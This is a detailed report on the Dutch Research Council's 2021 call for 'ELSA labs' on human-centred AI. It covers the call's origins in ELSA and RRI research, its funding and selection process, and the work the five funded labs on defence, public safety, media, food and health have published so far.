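# The Dutch Research Council's call "Human-centred AI for an inclusive society" and the first ELSA labs

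## What an ELSA lab was meant to be

In 2021 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) and the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) launched a call for research proposals, "Human-centred AI for an inclusive society: towards an ecosystem of trust". It funded five "ELSA labs", consortia of researchers, companies, public bodies and civil society groups that work on AI applications and their ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) at the same time. The awards, made in January 2022, totalled more than €10.9 million, according to NWO's *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs* (2022).

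NWO, the national body that funds scientific research, ran the call as part of the Dutch Research Agenda. The Amsterdam research organisation Waag (2023) describes the agenda as a programme of socially oriented research that the education ministry commissioned in 2015. The coalition is a public-private partnership that dates from October 2019, when the Dutch government published its action plan for AI. By May 2021 it had more than 450 participants, according to *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (Kaag, 2021), a letter from the foreign minister to parliament. The coalition planned its ELSA labs with AiNed, the national investment programme for AI, in mind, though AiNed first appears in the funding record with the next ELSA call. AiNed's money comes from the National Growth Fund, which the applied research funder Regieorgaan SIA describes as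 a government fund for projects that secure long-term economic growth.

Five ministries initiated the 2021 call. NL AIC's announcement lists them as those responsible for defence; education, culture and science; the interior and kingdom relations; justice and security; and economic affairs and climate. "Human-centred AI", the phrase in the call's title, means AI that respects fundamental rights and public values. NL AIC often calls this "human centric" AI.

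### From the genome project to responsible innovation

ELSA began in American genetics. At a press conference in 1988, James Watson, the newly appointed head of the Human Genome Project, unexpectedly declared that the ethical and social implications of the work deserved separate research funding. The programme that followed in 1990 received 3 to 5 per cent of the genome institute's research budget and made the National Institutes of Health the largest public funder of bioethics in the world (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014, *Adapt or perish?*). The Americans called it ELSI, with an I for "implications". European funders replaced the I with an A for "aspects" in 1994, under the EU's Fourth Framework Programme for research. "Implications" suggests that ethical and social issues result from the technology, whereas "aspects" leaves open whether they also shape it.

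Funding agencies coined the ELSA label, and a research practice then developed under it. The practice grew large in the Netherlands, where the Netherlands Genomics Initiative spent 5 per cent of its budget on ELSA work. Its Centre for Society and Genomics, founded in 2004, ran about fifty projects alongside fifteen other genomics centres. The centre had €25 million, more than twice what the 2021 call awarded. Funders elsewhere extended ELSA research to nanotechnology and neurotechnology. Norway's research council ran an ELSA programme for twelve years before closing it, according to Forsberg (2015), in *ELSA and RRI*.

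These projects shared a style of research more than a discipline. ELSA researchers work close to the scientists, try to foresee problems while a technology is still being designed, combine disciplines, and treat contact with outside parties as part of the research. Zwart and colleagues consider working close to the scientists by far the most controversial of these habits, because it makes the researchers better informed but puts their independence in doubt. Foresight is limited by the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody can tell what effects a technology will have while it is still easy to change, and by the time those effects appear, changing it has become hard.

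Around 2010 the European Commission began to favour another phrase, "responsible research and innovation" (RRI). René von Schomberg, a Commission official, defined it as a transparent process in which innovators and societal actors respond to one another to make innovations and their marketable products acceptable, sustainable and desirable. He argued that RRI treats ethics as a stimulus, whereas ELSA had treated it as a constraint, and that RRI covers the whole path from research to distribution. Zwart and colleagues call this a caricature, because ELSA projects had for years sought out stakeholders and intervened early. They do consider RRI's emphasis on jobs, competitiveness and partnership with industry new. In its own programme of this kind, NWO told applicants to pursue socio-economic goals together with companies, and fixed in advance the issues they were to address.

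Most researchers who have compared ELSA and RRI find that they differ in emphasis. Some go further and regard the change of name as a practical adjustment to funders' language. When ELSA came back into favour, Ryan and Blok warned in *Stop re-inventing the wheel* (2023) that new ELSA projects might repeat work already done under the RRI heading. The Dutch labs took the ELSA name and kept RRI's industrial partners.

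### The position paper of July 2021

The coalition had been working with the idea of ELSA labs since the end of 2019. It complained in *All the signs are in place for ELSA Labs and human centred AI* (NL AIC, 2021) that developers usually bring citizens in at the very end, when little room is left for major changes. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology in the coalition's working group on human-centred AI, added that the debate focused on what people do not want from AI and neglected what they do want. That is close to von Schomberg's case for RRI.

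The fullest statement of the idea is NL AIC's *Elsa labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI*, a position paper that Anne Fleur van Veenstra, Liesbet van Zoonen and Natali Helberger edited in July 2021. Helberger went on to lead one of the five funded labs. Both the paper and the call announcement predate the awards, so they are evidence of what the sponsors intended, not of what any lab achieved.

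The editors mainly argue that human-centred AI, as most people practise it, is too narrow. Computer scientists ask whether a system works well for its user, lawyers ask whether it respects the individual's rights, and ethical design methods mostly protect the end user's autonomy. This leaves out civic goals and public values. The editors therefore want a lab to serve public values as well as individual users. They also give a practical reason: officials and citizens find it easier to talk about public values than about "ethics". They concede that this makes the work harder, since one inventory they cite lists 72 distinct public values and there is no formula for ranking them. They conclude that a lab has to keep working out what counts as public value, which will raise questions about power and democratic control.

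The editors also disagree with their own funder, the National Growth Fund, which had recommended two planning tools, "Society Readiness Levels" and "Pathways to Impact". They consider both somewhat behind current research, because the tools are based on the assumption that a technology matures in a straight line and then has its impact. They also find that the AiNed plans treat AI as a fairly neutral resource that different groups can use for different ends. Critics object that groups differ in their power to use it. The editors add that this assumption holds only in a reasonably peaceful society, and they did not think the Netherlands was one in 2021, citing protests against 5G masts, wind turbines and vaccines.

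From all this the paper arrives at seven requirements. In plain words, an ELSA lab should:

1. work on a problem that matters to society, for example one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
2. gather tested and documented findings together with the various parties concerned;
3. develop solutions by design methods, improving them in repeated rounds in real-life settings;
4. use data-heavy and algorithmic techniques to do so;
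5. give government, business, knowledge institutions and civil society, including citizens, equal responsibility for the work (the "quadruple helix");
6. share its findings with those involved and with the public;
7. take responsibility for scaling its solutions up.

According to NL AIC's *Magazine ELSA Labs september 2023* (2023), the coalition judged new initiatives against a seven-item framework and awarded the NL AIC Label, a formal mark of recognition, to those that passed. The label did not entitle initiatives to funding, which NWO allocated by its own criteria. NL AIC stated that it had no role in the allocation.

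### The case against ELSA, and the reply

The position paper acknowledges that ELSA has a poor reputation in some quarters. It reports that researchers in Norway felt programme designers had too often added ELSA to innovation programmes that were already fixed, and had used it to gain legitimacy. It also relays a warning that ELSA researchers may become "handmaidens" of new technologies, and quotes the sociologist Adam Hedgecoe, who saw ELSA as a rhetorical device for winning over policymakers and funders. Forsberg records a blunter criticism, that the small sums spent on ELSA are a public relations exercise that keeps the researchers busy and critical groups at bay.

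Zwart and colleagues dispute these charges, arguing that American ELSI research included sharply critical scholarship, such as Lily Kay's work on the ties between molecular genetics and the militarisation of American science. *Reflection as a Deliberative and Distributed Practice* notes that some commentators made the opposite complaint, that ELSA was too preoccupied with risks and downsides.

The position paper responds by proposing to change how people make AI. The editors write that teaching data scientists some ethics or arranging a session with a philosopher is not enough. The parties should create the system jointly from the first design onwards ("co-creation"). They should build it so that people can object to what it does and the system can respond, which the editors, following earlier design research, call "contestability by design". People need transparency to be able to object,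 and the editors note that under European data protection law it often comes only after the fact. The work should also take place where people will use the system and continue after its introduction, because a technology keeps changing in use.

On paper, this answers the complaint about add-ons well enough. The "handmaiden" charge is harder to answer. Companies share responsibility and everyone in the lab has a duty to scale up, which brings ELSA researchers closer to the developers than ever. None of the seven requirements protects their independence or provides for cases where the right advice is to stop. The editors also reduce contestability to a rule that all four kinds of partner must take part, but a consortium can follow that rule and still build a system that gives the people it affects no way to object.

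The editors cite the consensus panels of the Danish Board of Technology as an impressive example of citizen involvement, but admit that such panels typically suffer from self-selection. People with the interest, time and means turn up, while those who do not use the technology often stay away. Not all citizens have the basic knowledge needed for meaningful debate about AI, either. The paper says only that citizen involvement "may require specific attention", although requirement five makes citizens equal partners. In *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced*, van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues in Rotterdam and Delft have since discussed another side of the problem, ELSA work in neighbourhoods where trust is low and where, as the title indicates, there has already been too much research.

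### What scholars have said since

A candid recent assessment of ELSA comes from quantum technology. In *ELSA as an asset to the EU Quantum Act*, Schmidt, Seskir and Vermaas (2026) urge the EU to build ELSA expertise into its planned law on quantum technologies, and insist that this expertise is not a secondary add-on. But they also ask why European priorities are moving away from what ELSA scholars have long recommended. They answer that the arguments may persuade policymakers less than they did a few years ago, now that security, speed and competition dominate, and that in some discussions ELSA has been reduced to risk assessment and regulation after the fact. They therefore present ELSA as a strategic asset and a possible selling point for European technology. This may well work better with EU policymakers, but it also comes close to what Hedgecoe had in mind. They are aware of that danger,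 and say they do not want to reduce ELSA to strategic vocabulary.

Ryan and Blok (2025) write directly about the Dutch labs in *What's Economics Got to Do with It?*, and Blok leads one of the five. They find that ELSA still has little methodological grounding three decades after its introduction, but their own focus is economics. Of the 16 relevant papers they found in a literature search, ten did not address economics at all. Yet it was the most discussed topic in four workshops with 32 AI professionals, although the hosts had not raised it. Ryan and Blok want labs to study costs, business models and market incentives, and to bring in economists. They argue that companies will ignore ELSA if its researchers leave out economics.

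They stop short of making economics a fourth pillar beside ethics, law and society, because economic interests already lead the debate on AI and ELSA exists to make room for what that debate neglects. They also acknowledge the risk of "ELSA-washing", in which a company advertises itself as ELSA-proof and carries on as before. To prevent this, they propose safeguards, red lines and some assurance that companies adopt the recommendations. The seven requirements of 2021 include no such protections.

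*ELSA Labs for responsible AI* is more hopeful, and places the labs between two families of existing methods. One family turns values into concrete design choices but tends to overlook power and structural problems, while the other is good at dialogue but struggles to change any design. On this view, a lab could combine their strengths. The sponsors did not treat the method as settled. When NL AIC announced the awards, it said the five labs were expected to propose a joint "network project" that would generalise their results and produce a blueprint for an ELSA lab. NL AIC said it was meanwhile aiming for thirty labs by 2027.

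### "An ecosystem of trust"

The call's title ends with a phrase from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which set out two goals, an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust". The Dutch government adopted both. Kaag's letter of May 2021 explains that the ecosystem of trust creates the conditions for safe, human-centred AI, so that the country can reap the economic and social benefits. The letter also broadens the phrase to include not only regulation but also showing that AI can help with social problems, and gives the example of an ELSA lab on preventing poverty and debt.

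The call uses "ecosystem of trust" in this wider sense. Research under it should support innovations that safeguard public values, respect human rights and "can count on public support", and thereby help to build such an ecosystem. NL AIC's announcement does not mention the White Paper. The position paper refers to the Commission's twin axes of "trust and excellence", but cites a Commission communication of April 2021 rather than the White Paper. The wording makes a European origin very likely, but the explicit link comes from the government's letter.

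Public support is an awkward thing to ask of research because a lab can earn it either by making a system more deserving of trust or by making people more willing to accept the system as it is. ELSA's critics had always suspected it of doing the second. In the AiNed call that followed, the sponsors again asked for innovations that can count on public support, according to the industry body Holland High Tech.

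## The money, the rules and the selection

NWO had €11,730,000 for labs of this kind and planned to fund five with about €2 million each. These figures come from *Consortia Prepare for NWA Synergy Programma Call on AI at HSD Campus* (2021), a notice from Security Delta, a network of security organisations in The Hague that helped applicants prepare. This was a large call for the Dutch Research Agenda. Its ten themed programmes set up with ministries in 2020, on subjects such as polar tourism and inland shipping, had between €3 million and €4.5 million each.

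AI got more money because it was the first subject of a new type of call. Education minister Ingrid van Engelshoven explained the plan to parliament on 25 June 2021 in the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Wetenschapsbudget* (2021). The agenda would include one big call a year on a "synergy theme", a subject that cuts across ministries and economic sectors. At most €7.5 million would come from the agenda, and ministries and other organisations would bring the total to about €15 million.

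The AI call's budget was about €3.3 million less than that total. The minister may have been counting consortium partners' contributions to their own projects, which would not appear in NWO's budget, but this is not clear from the letter. Since the agenda's share was capped at €7.5 million, at least €4.2 million of the call's budget, or 36 per cent, must have come from elsewhere. Some of it was start-up money from the economic affairs ministry. In their announcements, the sponsors did not state what the other ministries paid, or whether all of them paid.

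### Nine weeks from outline to proposal

Applicants had to submit an "initiative" by 2 September 2021, attend a matchmaking meeting on 9 September and hand in a full proposal by 4 November. NWO announced the winners on 28 January 2022.

An initiative is a short description of a research plan and the consortium behind it, which may still be looking for members. NWO had used this step since 2019 in the agenda's main competition for research consortia, where it publishes the descriptions on its website. Van Engelshoven said the step helps potential partners find each other and keeps research from splintering into many small, similar projects. Lead applicants in that competition must also inform their institution's board, which encourages universities to weed out weak plans themselves.

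These rules responded to a problem that parliament had raised with the minister, Van Engelshoven. In the latest round of the main competition, researchers submitted 400 short pre-applications. NWO advised 93 of them to continue, 92 submitted full proposals, and 21 received funding. She saw the numbers as a sign of healthy interest, but conceded that researchers had spent a great deal of time on plans that were not funded.

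It is unknown whether the AI call was as crowded, because NWO's award notice and the announcements by the coalition and the five winners do not give the number of initiatives or full proposals.

### Who competed with whom

NWO divided the grants into four subject categories: defence; justice and security; culture and media; and all other societal challenges. All the projects fell under a single theme, the economy and domestic governance. According to NL AIC, the first three categories received one award each and the fourth received two.

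The categories closely match the five ministries that initiated the call. The defence and justice ministries each had their own category, culture and media fall to the education and culture ministry, and the overarching theme covers the work of the economic affairs and interior ministries. In effect, the ministries decided which parts of society the labs would study and left the researchers to decide how, which fits Holland High Tech's description of the five labs as "demand-driven from public parties".

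The even spread suggests that NWO compared proposals within each category, so that military proposals, for example, competed with each other. It is unclear from the announcements whether NWO had fixed the split beforehand. If it had, the five winners were not necessarily the five best proposals, because the second-best defence proposal could have lost to a weaker one about the media. Sponsors who want to cover several fields may accept this.

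The fourth category, unlike the others, was for every subject that lacked a category of its own. Its two places went to labs with little in common, one on food systems led from Wageningen and one on health led from Groningen. Neither the agriculture ministry nor the health ministry was among the call's initiators.

Around the time the call opened, NL AIC gave its label to six planned labs it considered promising, which gives an idea of how wide the field could be. Their subjects were poverty and debt, healthy living, learning, public policy, digital models of cities, and the media. Only the media lab clearly fit one of the first three categories, and it is also the only one of the six that appears under the same name among the winners. NL AIC did not report which of the other five applied, so they may not have been rejected.

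### How the consortia formed

The search for partners began long before the compulsory meeting. In May 2021 Emile Aarts, who chaired the coalition's working group on human-centred AI, said that some parties had already come forward with plans for a lab. He promised an open procedure in which organisations outside the coalition could also apply, and NL AIC offered to help organisations find partners.

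The best-documented case is in The Hague. In the last week of August, a week before initiatives were due, Security Delta hosted three workshops for consortia working on peace, justice and security. The justice and defence ministries, both initiators of the call, helped organise them. More than 40 people took part. Applicants looking for partners could contact a Security Delta employee who was also secretary of the coalition's working group in that field.

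Security Delta's *Two ELSA Labs on 'Human-Centered AI for an Inclusive Society'* (2022) describes two winning labs. One is the defence lab, led by the applied research organisation TNO, and the other is AI-MAPS, a public safety lab led by Erasmus University Rotterdam. With support from the city of The Hague, Security Delta had put the two consortia in touch with relevant organisations and hosted workshops for them. It also joined both consortia. In NL AIC's lists of partners, the defence consortium has nine members, five of which also belong to AI-MAPS: TNO, Security Delta, Leiden University, TU Delft and The Hague University of Applied Sciences.

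Much of the matchmaking took place in an existing regional network before the official meeting, so a civil society group that first heard of the call in September would have found the main roles already filled. None of this is improper. Ministries that want research on their own problems have good reason to tell applicants what those problems are, and the workshops may have helped losing applicants too.

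The timetable also suggests this. Applicants had to describe their plan and consortium a week before the matchmaking meeting, so the meeting could enlarge or merge consortia but could hardly create new ones. At least one winner, the media lab in Amsterdam, already had a name, a programme and the coalition's label.

### What compulsory matchmaking gains and costs

Matchmaking is useful for a call like this because an ELSA lab needs partners from all four groups in the quadruple helix, and few applicants know people in every group. A compulsory meeting gives outsiders at least one chance to meet the leading applicants. It also lets applicants with similar plans find each other while they can still join forces, which saves work for both applicants and assessors.

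The drawbacks are also easy to see, though there is less evidence about them. Applicants must show their plans to competitors eight weeks before the deadline. Where a category has only one award, two rival groups that meet have a strong reason to merge. If they do, the committee sees one large proposal instead of two different ideas.

Large consortia can spread a grant thinly. AI-MAPS brought together more than 26 organisations on a grant of just over €2 million, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam. An equal split among 26 would give each about €77,000 for five or six years of work, though the consortium may have divided the money differently. Large partners such as Google and Deloitte can fund their own participation, but small civic groups usually cannot, so their chance of being equal partners depends heavily on how a consortium divides its grant.

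NWO's later decisions offer some indirect evidence about the value of organised matchmaking. It had the Dutch Research Agenda evaluated in 2022 and then changed the rules of the main competition. Under NWO's *NWA ORC 2024*, the procedure includes two collaborative workshops for each theme, meant to contribute to "broad, innovative consortia". NWO evidently thought organised matchmaking was worth extending, but its judgement does not show that consortia formed this way do better research.

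The schedule of the AI call also favoured partners who already knew each other over newcomers, an advantage that matchmaking is supposed to reduce. Partners who first met at the matchmaking meeting had only eight weeks before the deadline to design a project together with citizens.

### The committee and its criteria

An independent NWO committee assessed the proposals, and NL AIC had no part in allocating the money. This separation mattered because many of its participants were potential applicants, and one of the winners, Natali Helberger, had co-edited the coalition's position paper.

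The separation applied to the choice among proposals. The coalition had plenty of influence before that stage. It launched the call with NWO, developed the idea of the ELSA lab and helped applicants find partners. Its statements leave some doubt about the status of its seven requirements. In May 2021 Aarts said that partnerships applying for the money would have to meet at least those seven, but NWO used its own criteria. NWO may have adopted some of the seven, and its call was similar in spirit. According to Security Delta, consortia had to work on concrete cases with citizens and government, and develop solutions that could be generalised and scaled up.

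The published announcements do not show how the committee scored proposals against these aims. They leave out the committee's members, the assessment criteria and their weights, who could act as lead applicant, and how much partners had to contribute in cash or in kind. The weights matter because a committee that gives most weight to scientific quality will favour experienced university groups, while one that gives most weight to cooperation with citizens may choose quite different labs. Universities or their medical centres lead four of the five winning consortia, and TNO leads the fifth. This would be expected if scientific record counted heavily, but also if only research institutions were allowed to apply.

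### What the five labs received

The awards came to more than €10.9 million, an average of about €2.18 million a lab. NWO announced the total, and the Asser Institute (2022), a partner in the defence lab, repeated it a few days later. Other figures circulate, and nearly all are compatible with this total.

The "more than €11 million" in the coalition's text about its label refers to the €11.73 million available before the awards, while the "more than €10 million" in NWO's headline refers to the amount awarded. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported more than €10 million in total and €2 million for each consortium.

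Only Leiden University's figure of €2.1 million for each lab cannot be right for all five, because the total would be €10.5 million, at least €0.4 million too little. The media lab received €2.1 million, according to the University of Amsterdam (2022), but the health lab received €2.2 million, according to the University of Groningen's *ELSA Labs are awarded funding by the NWO* (2022). If both amounts are correct to the nearest hundred thousand euros, the other three labs must have received about €2.2 million each on average. The differences are small, and nothing suggests that NWO favoured one field over another.

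### The remaining €0.83 million

Subtracting €10.9 million from the budget leaves at most €0.83 million, about 7 per cent. This money may well have gone to the labs' joint network project. When NWO announced the awards in January 2022, the winners already knew they were to submit a joint proposal for it in June, so NWO presumably had some money in mind. It approved the project later that year, and NL AIC presented the grant as part of the same programme, with the same five ministries as initiators.

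However, UMCG's *Network project 'Generating impact with ELSA labs' honoured by NWO* refers to "new funding". Mirjam Plantinga, a researcher at UMCG, the medical centre in Groningen, leads the project. The phrase could mean money from another source or a second grant from the same budget. Neither UMCG nor NL AIC gave an amount, which would help to show which it was. NL AIC reported only that the funding was secure, would last six years and would start on 1 January 2023. The leftover money may have paid for all or part of the network project, or NWO may have spent it on something else, such as running the call.

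## The five funded labs and what they have published

The five labs started work in 2022 without an agreed method. In *Human-centred AI for an inclusive society*, a blog post for 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, a researcher described attempting a first draft of an "ELSA methodology". The researcher wrote that nobody, themselves included, had known what one would look like. The draft covered research, development and deployment, and began with identifying the values at stake. Much of what the labs have published since is also about method.

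Each lab involves about 20 researchers, according to Ryan and Blok. The labs should all still be running, and several of the studies described here were unfinished when the researchers reported on them. The table shows how the labs began, based on NL AIC's announcement of the awards.

| Lab | Leader and host in 2022 | Question | Main kinds of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA Lab Defence | Jurriaan van Diggelen, TNO | Which military uses of AI are acceptable, and under what conditions? | Defence ministry, military academy, universities, security organisations |
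| AI-MAPS | Gabriele Jacobs, Erasmus University Rotterdam | How can authorities, companies and residents jointly shape AI for public safety? | National police, Google, Deloitte, smaller technology firms, a housing association, an art academy |
| AI, Media and Democracy Lab | Natali Helberger, University of Amsterdam | How does AI affect the democratic role of the media? | Broadcasters including the BBC, a newspaper publisher, the media regulator, cultural institutions |
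| AI for Sustainable Food Systems | Vincent Blok, Wageningen University | How can developers deal with ELSA questions when they design AI for farming and food? | Regional government, a farmers' organisation, technology firms |
| ELSA-NN | Mirjam Plantinga, University Medical Center Groningen | What makes AI in health care trustworthy, especially for people of low socioeconomic status? | Patient organisations, an anti-poverty group, the city of Groningen, health technology firms |

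### Defence

The founders of the defence lab thought that as long as nobody knew which military AI systems were acceptable, armed forces might use AI in too many situations without considering the consequences, or avoid it out of ignorance or fear. According to HCSS, a think tank in the consortium, the lab's central question is how the defence ministry can stay competitive and at the forefront of military innovation while respecting ethical, legal and societal values. The lab therefore starts from the ministry's wish to use AI, though it may still find a particular system unacceptable.

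The lab follows developments abroad, studies how soldiers and the public see military AI, and adapts existing design methods to military cases. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE* gives semi-autonomous robots and AI against "cognitive warfare" (hostile attempts to influence how a population thinks) as examples of such cases. In the Netherlands AI Coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (2024), Ivana Akrum and Marlijn Heijnen describe their work on "team design patterns", which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide a task. A pattern might specify who monitors the surroundings, who gives and explains advice, and who decides. In 2024 they were still investigating whether such patterns help with ELSA problems in the military.

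Researchers connected with the lab disagree about cognitive warfare. In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, Van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025) argue that foreign information operations on social media seriously endanger democratic societies, and that AI is likely to make these operations worse. They argue that human defenders may be overwhelmed and so need AI to match the scale and speed of the attacks. Van Diggelen's three co-authors work for Australia's defence research agency.

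Henning Lahmann, a legal scholar whom Leiden University lists as a contact for the lab, had already taken nearly the opposite view. In *European Security and the Threat of 'Cognitive Warfare'* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), he argued that letting Western governments use such systems would probably do more harm than good to citizens' rights and to the democracy they are supposed to protect. Lahmann, Custers and Scott followed with a legal analysis, *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (2025). Bart Custers is on the lab's list of members.

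The disagreement is largely about whether foreign manipulation of public debate is a greater danger than a government that uses AI to police that debate. Design proposals and legal analysis can clarify that question, but they cannot show how well a countermeasure would work or how often officials would misuse it. The NWO grant may not have paid for these papers. Still, people in the lab's own circle publicly oppose an application its leader is working on, which is some evidence against the "handmaiden" charge.

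The lab's plans for industry are more worrying. It hopes to become an independent agency that advises on military AI, and wants the ministry to take ELSA considerations into account when it specifies and buys equipment. It also planned to invite defence companies, large and small, onto its advisory board. These companies could then help steer a body whose advice affects their sales, and the plan HCSS published includes no rules on conflicts of interest.

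### Public safety

AI-MAPS studies neighbourhood disorder, serious crime, and crowds and events, according to The Hague University of Applied Sciences (THUAS). Its researchers begin with a single object, such as a smart lamp post, and ask who makes it, who uses it, who decided to install it and what problem it should solve. They then widen the inquiry to everyone with a stake in the object. Marc Steen of TNO calls the approach ELSTA, with a T for "technological". Lawyers and ethicists discuss a concrete practice with engineers, police officers and citizens while it can still be changed, rather than waiting to judge whether a finished product is permissible.

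The first case was the police's use of digital surveillance at climate protests on the A12 motorway in The Hague. Majsa Storbeck, a doctoral researcher, observed blockades by the group Extinction Rebellion, shadowed police liaison officers, and spent time at headquarters with officers who search public online sources. By the end of 2023 the researchers had conducted about 45 interviews, mostly with activists and police officers, and had shared insights from each group with the other. A study like this can show how surveillance works in practice and how it feels to those involved, but not how many people stayed at home because of the cameras.

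The police's membership of the consortium was sensitive from the start. In February 2022, Erasmus Magazine suggested to Jacobs, in *Study on artificial intelligence is designed to stave off Big Brother*, that cities, police, technology companies and researchers working together on AI might look like Big Brother. She answered that the project was meant to prevent this. Some municipalities already used AI to detect whether protests were getting out of hand, and she wanted everyone concerned to have a say before a company finished such a product.

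Activist movements had declined to take part. Jacobs acknowledged this and said they were unlikely to talk to the police and the university. She sought other ways to involve people, such as guided walks on which participants answer questions about the city. Walks may well reach residents who would never attend a meeting, but they are no substitute for organised critics inside the consortium. Activists later gave interviews for the A12 study, but they were not partners with a say in the project.

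The lab did a later study in Lombardijen, a neighbourhood in the south of Rotterdam. Storbeck, Jacobs and two colleagues used AI to turn residents' wishes into pictures, which they discussed with city officials. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Residents, policymakers and academics are working together to build a safer Rotterdam*, Storbeck argues that ordinary consultation favours people who can write and talk like policymakers. Few residents would write to the council to ask for a meadow with horses because it would make them feel good, but a picture can convey the idea.

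The researchers found that residents associated safety more with care than with control. Litter made them feel less safe and greenery made them feel safer, and they thought the city cleaned the centre better than their own streets. Residents and officials both liked the idea of a neighbourhood vegetable garden. The university does not say how many people took part, and findings from one neighbourhood cannot be generalised to the whole city. The method also has a weakness, because image generators add details nobody asked for, and an attractive picture may win support for a plan that residents would have described differently. Storbeck warns against treating AI as a quick and cheap replacement for conversation.

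The university attributes this study to a national plan for the social sciences and humanities, not to the NWO grant. However, its *What a community garden can teach us about AI and public safety* describes the Lombardijen work as part of AI-MAPS, so the two programmes evidently overlap. The lab has since broadened its idea of safety further. In April 2026, Stamhuis's *When environmental harm becomes a public safety issue* announced a new case on air and water pollution with the Dutch environment and transport inspectorate.

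### Media and democracy

Helberger's lab had to change its plans when ChatGPT appeared in its first year. The researchers turned to generative AI and analysed the guidelines that media organisations around the world had drawn up for it. They also ran what the Netherlands AI Coalition calls a large-scale survey of citizens' attitudes to AI in journalism, but the coalition's magazine gives neither the sample nor the results.

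The work described in most detail is a pair of projects at the BBC, in which Hannes Cools and Anna Schjøtt Hansen examined how the broadcaster handles transparency and decision-making about AI. They observed and interviewed staff, then held three workshops to check their first findings and devise solutions. They presented the results in two internal reports in April 2024. The problems they identified included a lack of clarity and "decision asymmetries", which presumably means that some staff had much more influence over AI than others.

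By observing one organisation from the inside, researchers can find problems that a survey would miss. They learn less about a local newspaper, which has neither the BBC's money nor its legal staff. The researchers planned to co-write an article about the work with the BBC. This is a natural result of co-creation, but readers will find it harder to know how freely the researchers could criticise their host.

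Karthikeya Venkatraj, who works for the lab at the national research institute for mathematics and computer science (CWI), studies how media should tell audiences that AI was used to make something. The EU's AI Act includes transparency duties of this kind. Venkatraj held focus groups to find out what citizens want to know, and planned to use the answers in sessions where media partners design and test labels. It is difficult to make a label informative without making it distracting. There were no test results yet in 2024.

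### Food and farming

The Wageningen lab has no fixed location but "pops up" on farms or in technical laboratories, where researchers, companies, officials and civil society groups discuss a particular AI project and try out other designs. One case is software that helps diagnose health problems in cows during robotic milking. Another is a smart tray that weighs food and uses a camera to analyse how fast people eat.

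The tray is the most concrete example of how ELSA research can affect engineering. Florian Walter works on the technology and Luuk Stellinga on the ethics. Guido Camps, who leads the tray project, said the team had identified concerns about privacy and consent, and that these can determine whether the tray stores data locally, in the cloud or not at all. He did not say that the team had changed the tray because of these concerns.

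Stellinga also questions the phrase "human-centred AI", asking what its users mean by "human" and what place they leave for animals and the natural environment. The study is a philosophical analysis of concepts, so it can expose an assumption but not measure how much harm the assumption does. The question is fair for a lab that studies milking robots, because the robots affect the cow as much as the farmer, though it is also awkward for the programme, which has "human-centred" in its title.

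The lab's article on economics, by Ryan and Blok, is likewise a conceptual paper, supported by a small literature review. Their search returned 675 results, of which 646 were irrelevant. Many of these came from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, which shares the abbreviation. Six of the relevant papers addressed economics. Three did so indirectly, and three argued that ELSA research should include it. The review's findings therefore apply to work that uses the ELSA label, but the search may have missed similar research under other names.

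Ryan and Blok also reproduce van Hilten and colleagues' list of 23 ELSA aspects of AI in farming and food: eight ethical, seven legal and eight social. They include transparency, animal welfare and unequal power. A list this long helps a developer notice problems, but not decide between them when animal welfare conflicts with cost, for example. AgrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities for AI in agriculture, offers companies an "ELSA scan" and pop-up labs, so this approach is at least available to outsiders as a service.

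### Health

ELSA-NN studies whether AI in health care is available, how people use it and how well it performs. Its four cases concern genetic data, monitoring data, personal health data and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The lab wants to combine its findings in an online tool that guides developers and users through the ethical and legal questions. Its legal researchers also study what European data protection law requires in each case and how regulation influences trust in AI, according to the University of Groningen.

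Sara Soriano Longarón, a doctoral researcher, designed an online survey of the Dutch public. Each participant evaluates one of the lab's cases, assigned at random, and answers questions about personality, knowledge of AI and general attitudes towards it. Because the cases are assigned at random, the results can show whether people object more to one application than to another. But participants answer only once, so the survey cannot show whether better information would change their minds. Because it is online, it may also miss people with few digital skills, some of whom belong to the groups the lab most wants to help. The coalition's 2024 magazine describes the design but gives no results.

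The lab also works with artists, who help researchers imagine different futures for automated care and perhaps ask different questions. Judith van der Elst planned to monitor whether this changes the research, a useful precaution because art in science projects often serves only as publicity. A science truck visits more than 100 schools and reaches 25,000 pupils a year, but this is education and doesn't give citizens influence over AI.

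### How far citizens took part

Citizens in Lombardijen came closest to being partners. Storbeck wanted residents to be "co-researchers" who help choose the research questions, and the vegetable garden suggests that they did affect the outcome. ELSA-NN gives citizens a smaller but more regular role. Its patient and public advisory board meets four times a year and comments on all the lab's research. The lab does not say that the board can block a project.

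In the media lab, citizens mostly supply information through surveys and focus groups, while media companies help to design the products. In 2022, NL AIC listed no citizens' or consumer organisations among the partners of the food and defence labs. The food lab did include a farmers' organisation, and the defence lab invited civil society groups to international workshops in The Hague and London in 2023. This still falls far short of the coalition's requirement that civil society share equal responsibility. Secrecy may explain part of the shortfall in the defence lab, but it hardly explains the shortfall in the food lab.

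### What the labs changed

The labs report many insights but few practical effects so far. The BBC received two reports that the researchers expected to support its future practice. In Rotterdam, officials from the city's safety department responded enthusiastically to the Lombardijen approach at a seminar in December 2025, but the university mentions no new policy or budget. Storbeck noted that residents often expect their ideas to go unused, and urged the city to make small improvements before promising large ones.

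These accounts include no example of an AI system that a partner withdrew or redesigned because of a lab's findings. Partners may have made changes without announcing them, which is quite likely in policing and defence, and advice given early in a design leaves few traces. But AI-MAPS's stated aim, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition's *What social challenges in AI are being worked on?*, is to create applications that all parties can agree with and that demonstrably improve both public safety and social well-being. The lab has described cases, pictures and conversations, but not yet an application that achieves this aim.

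### The network project

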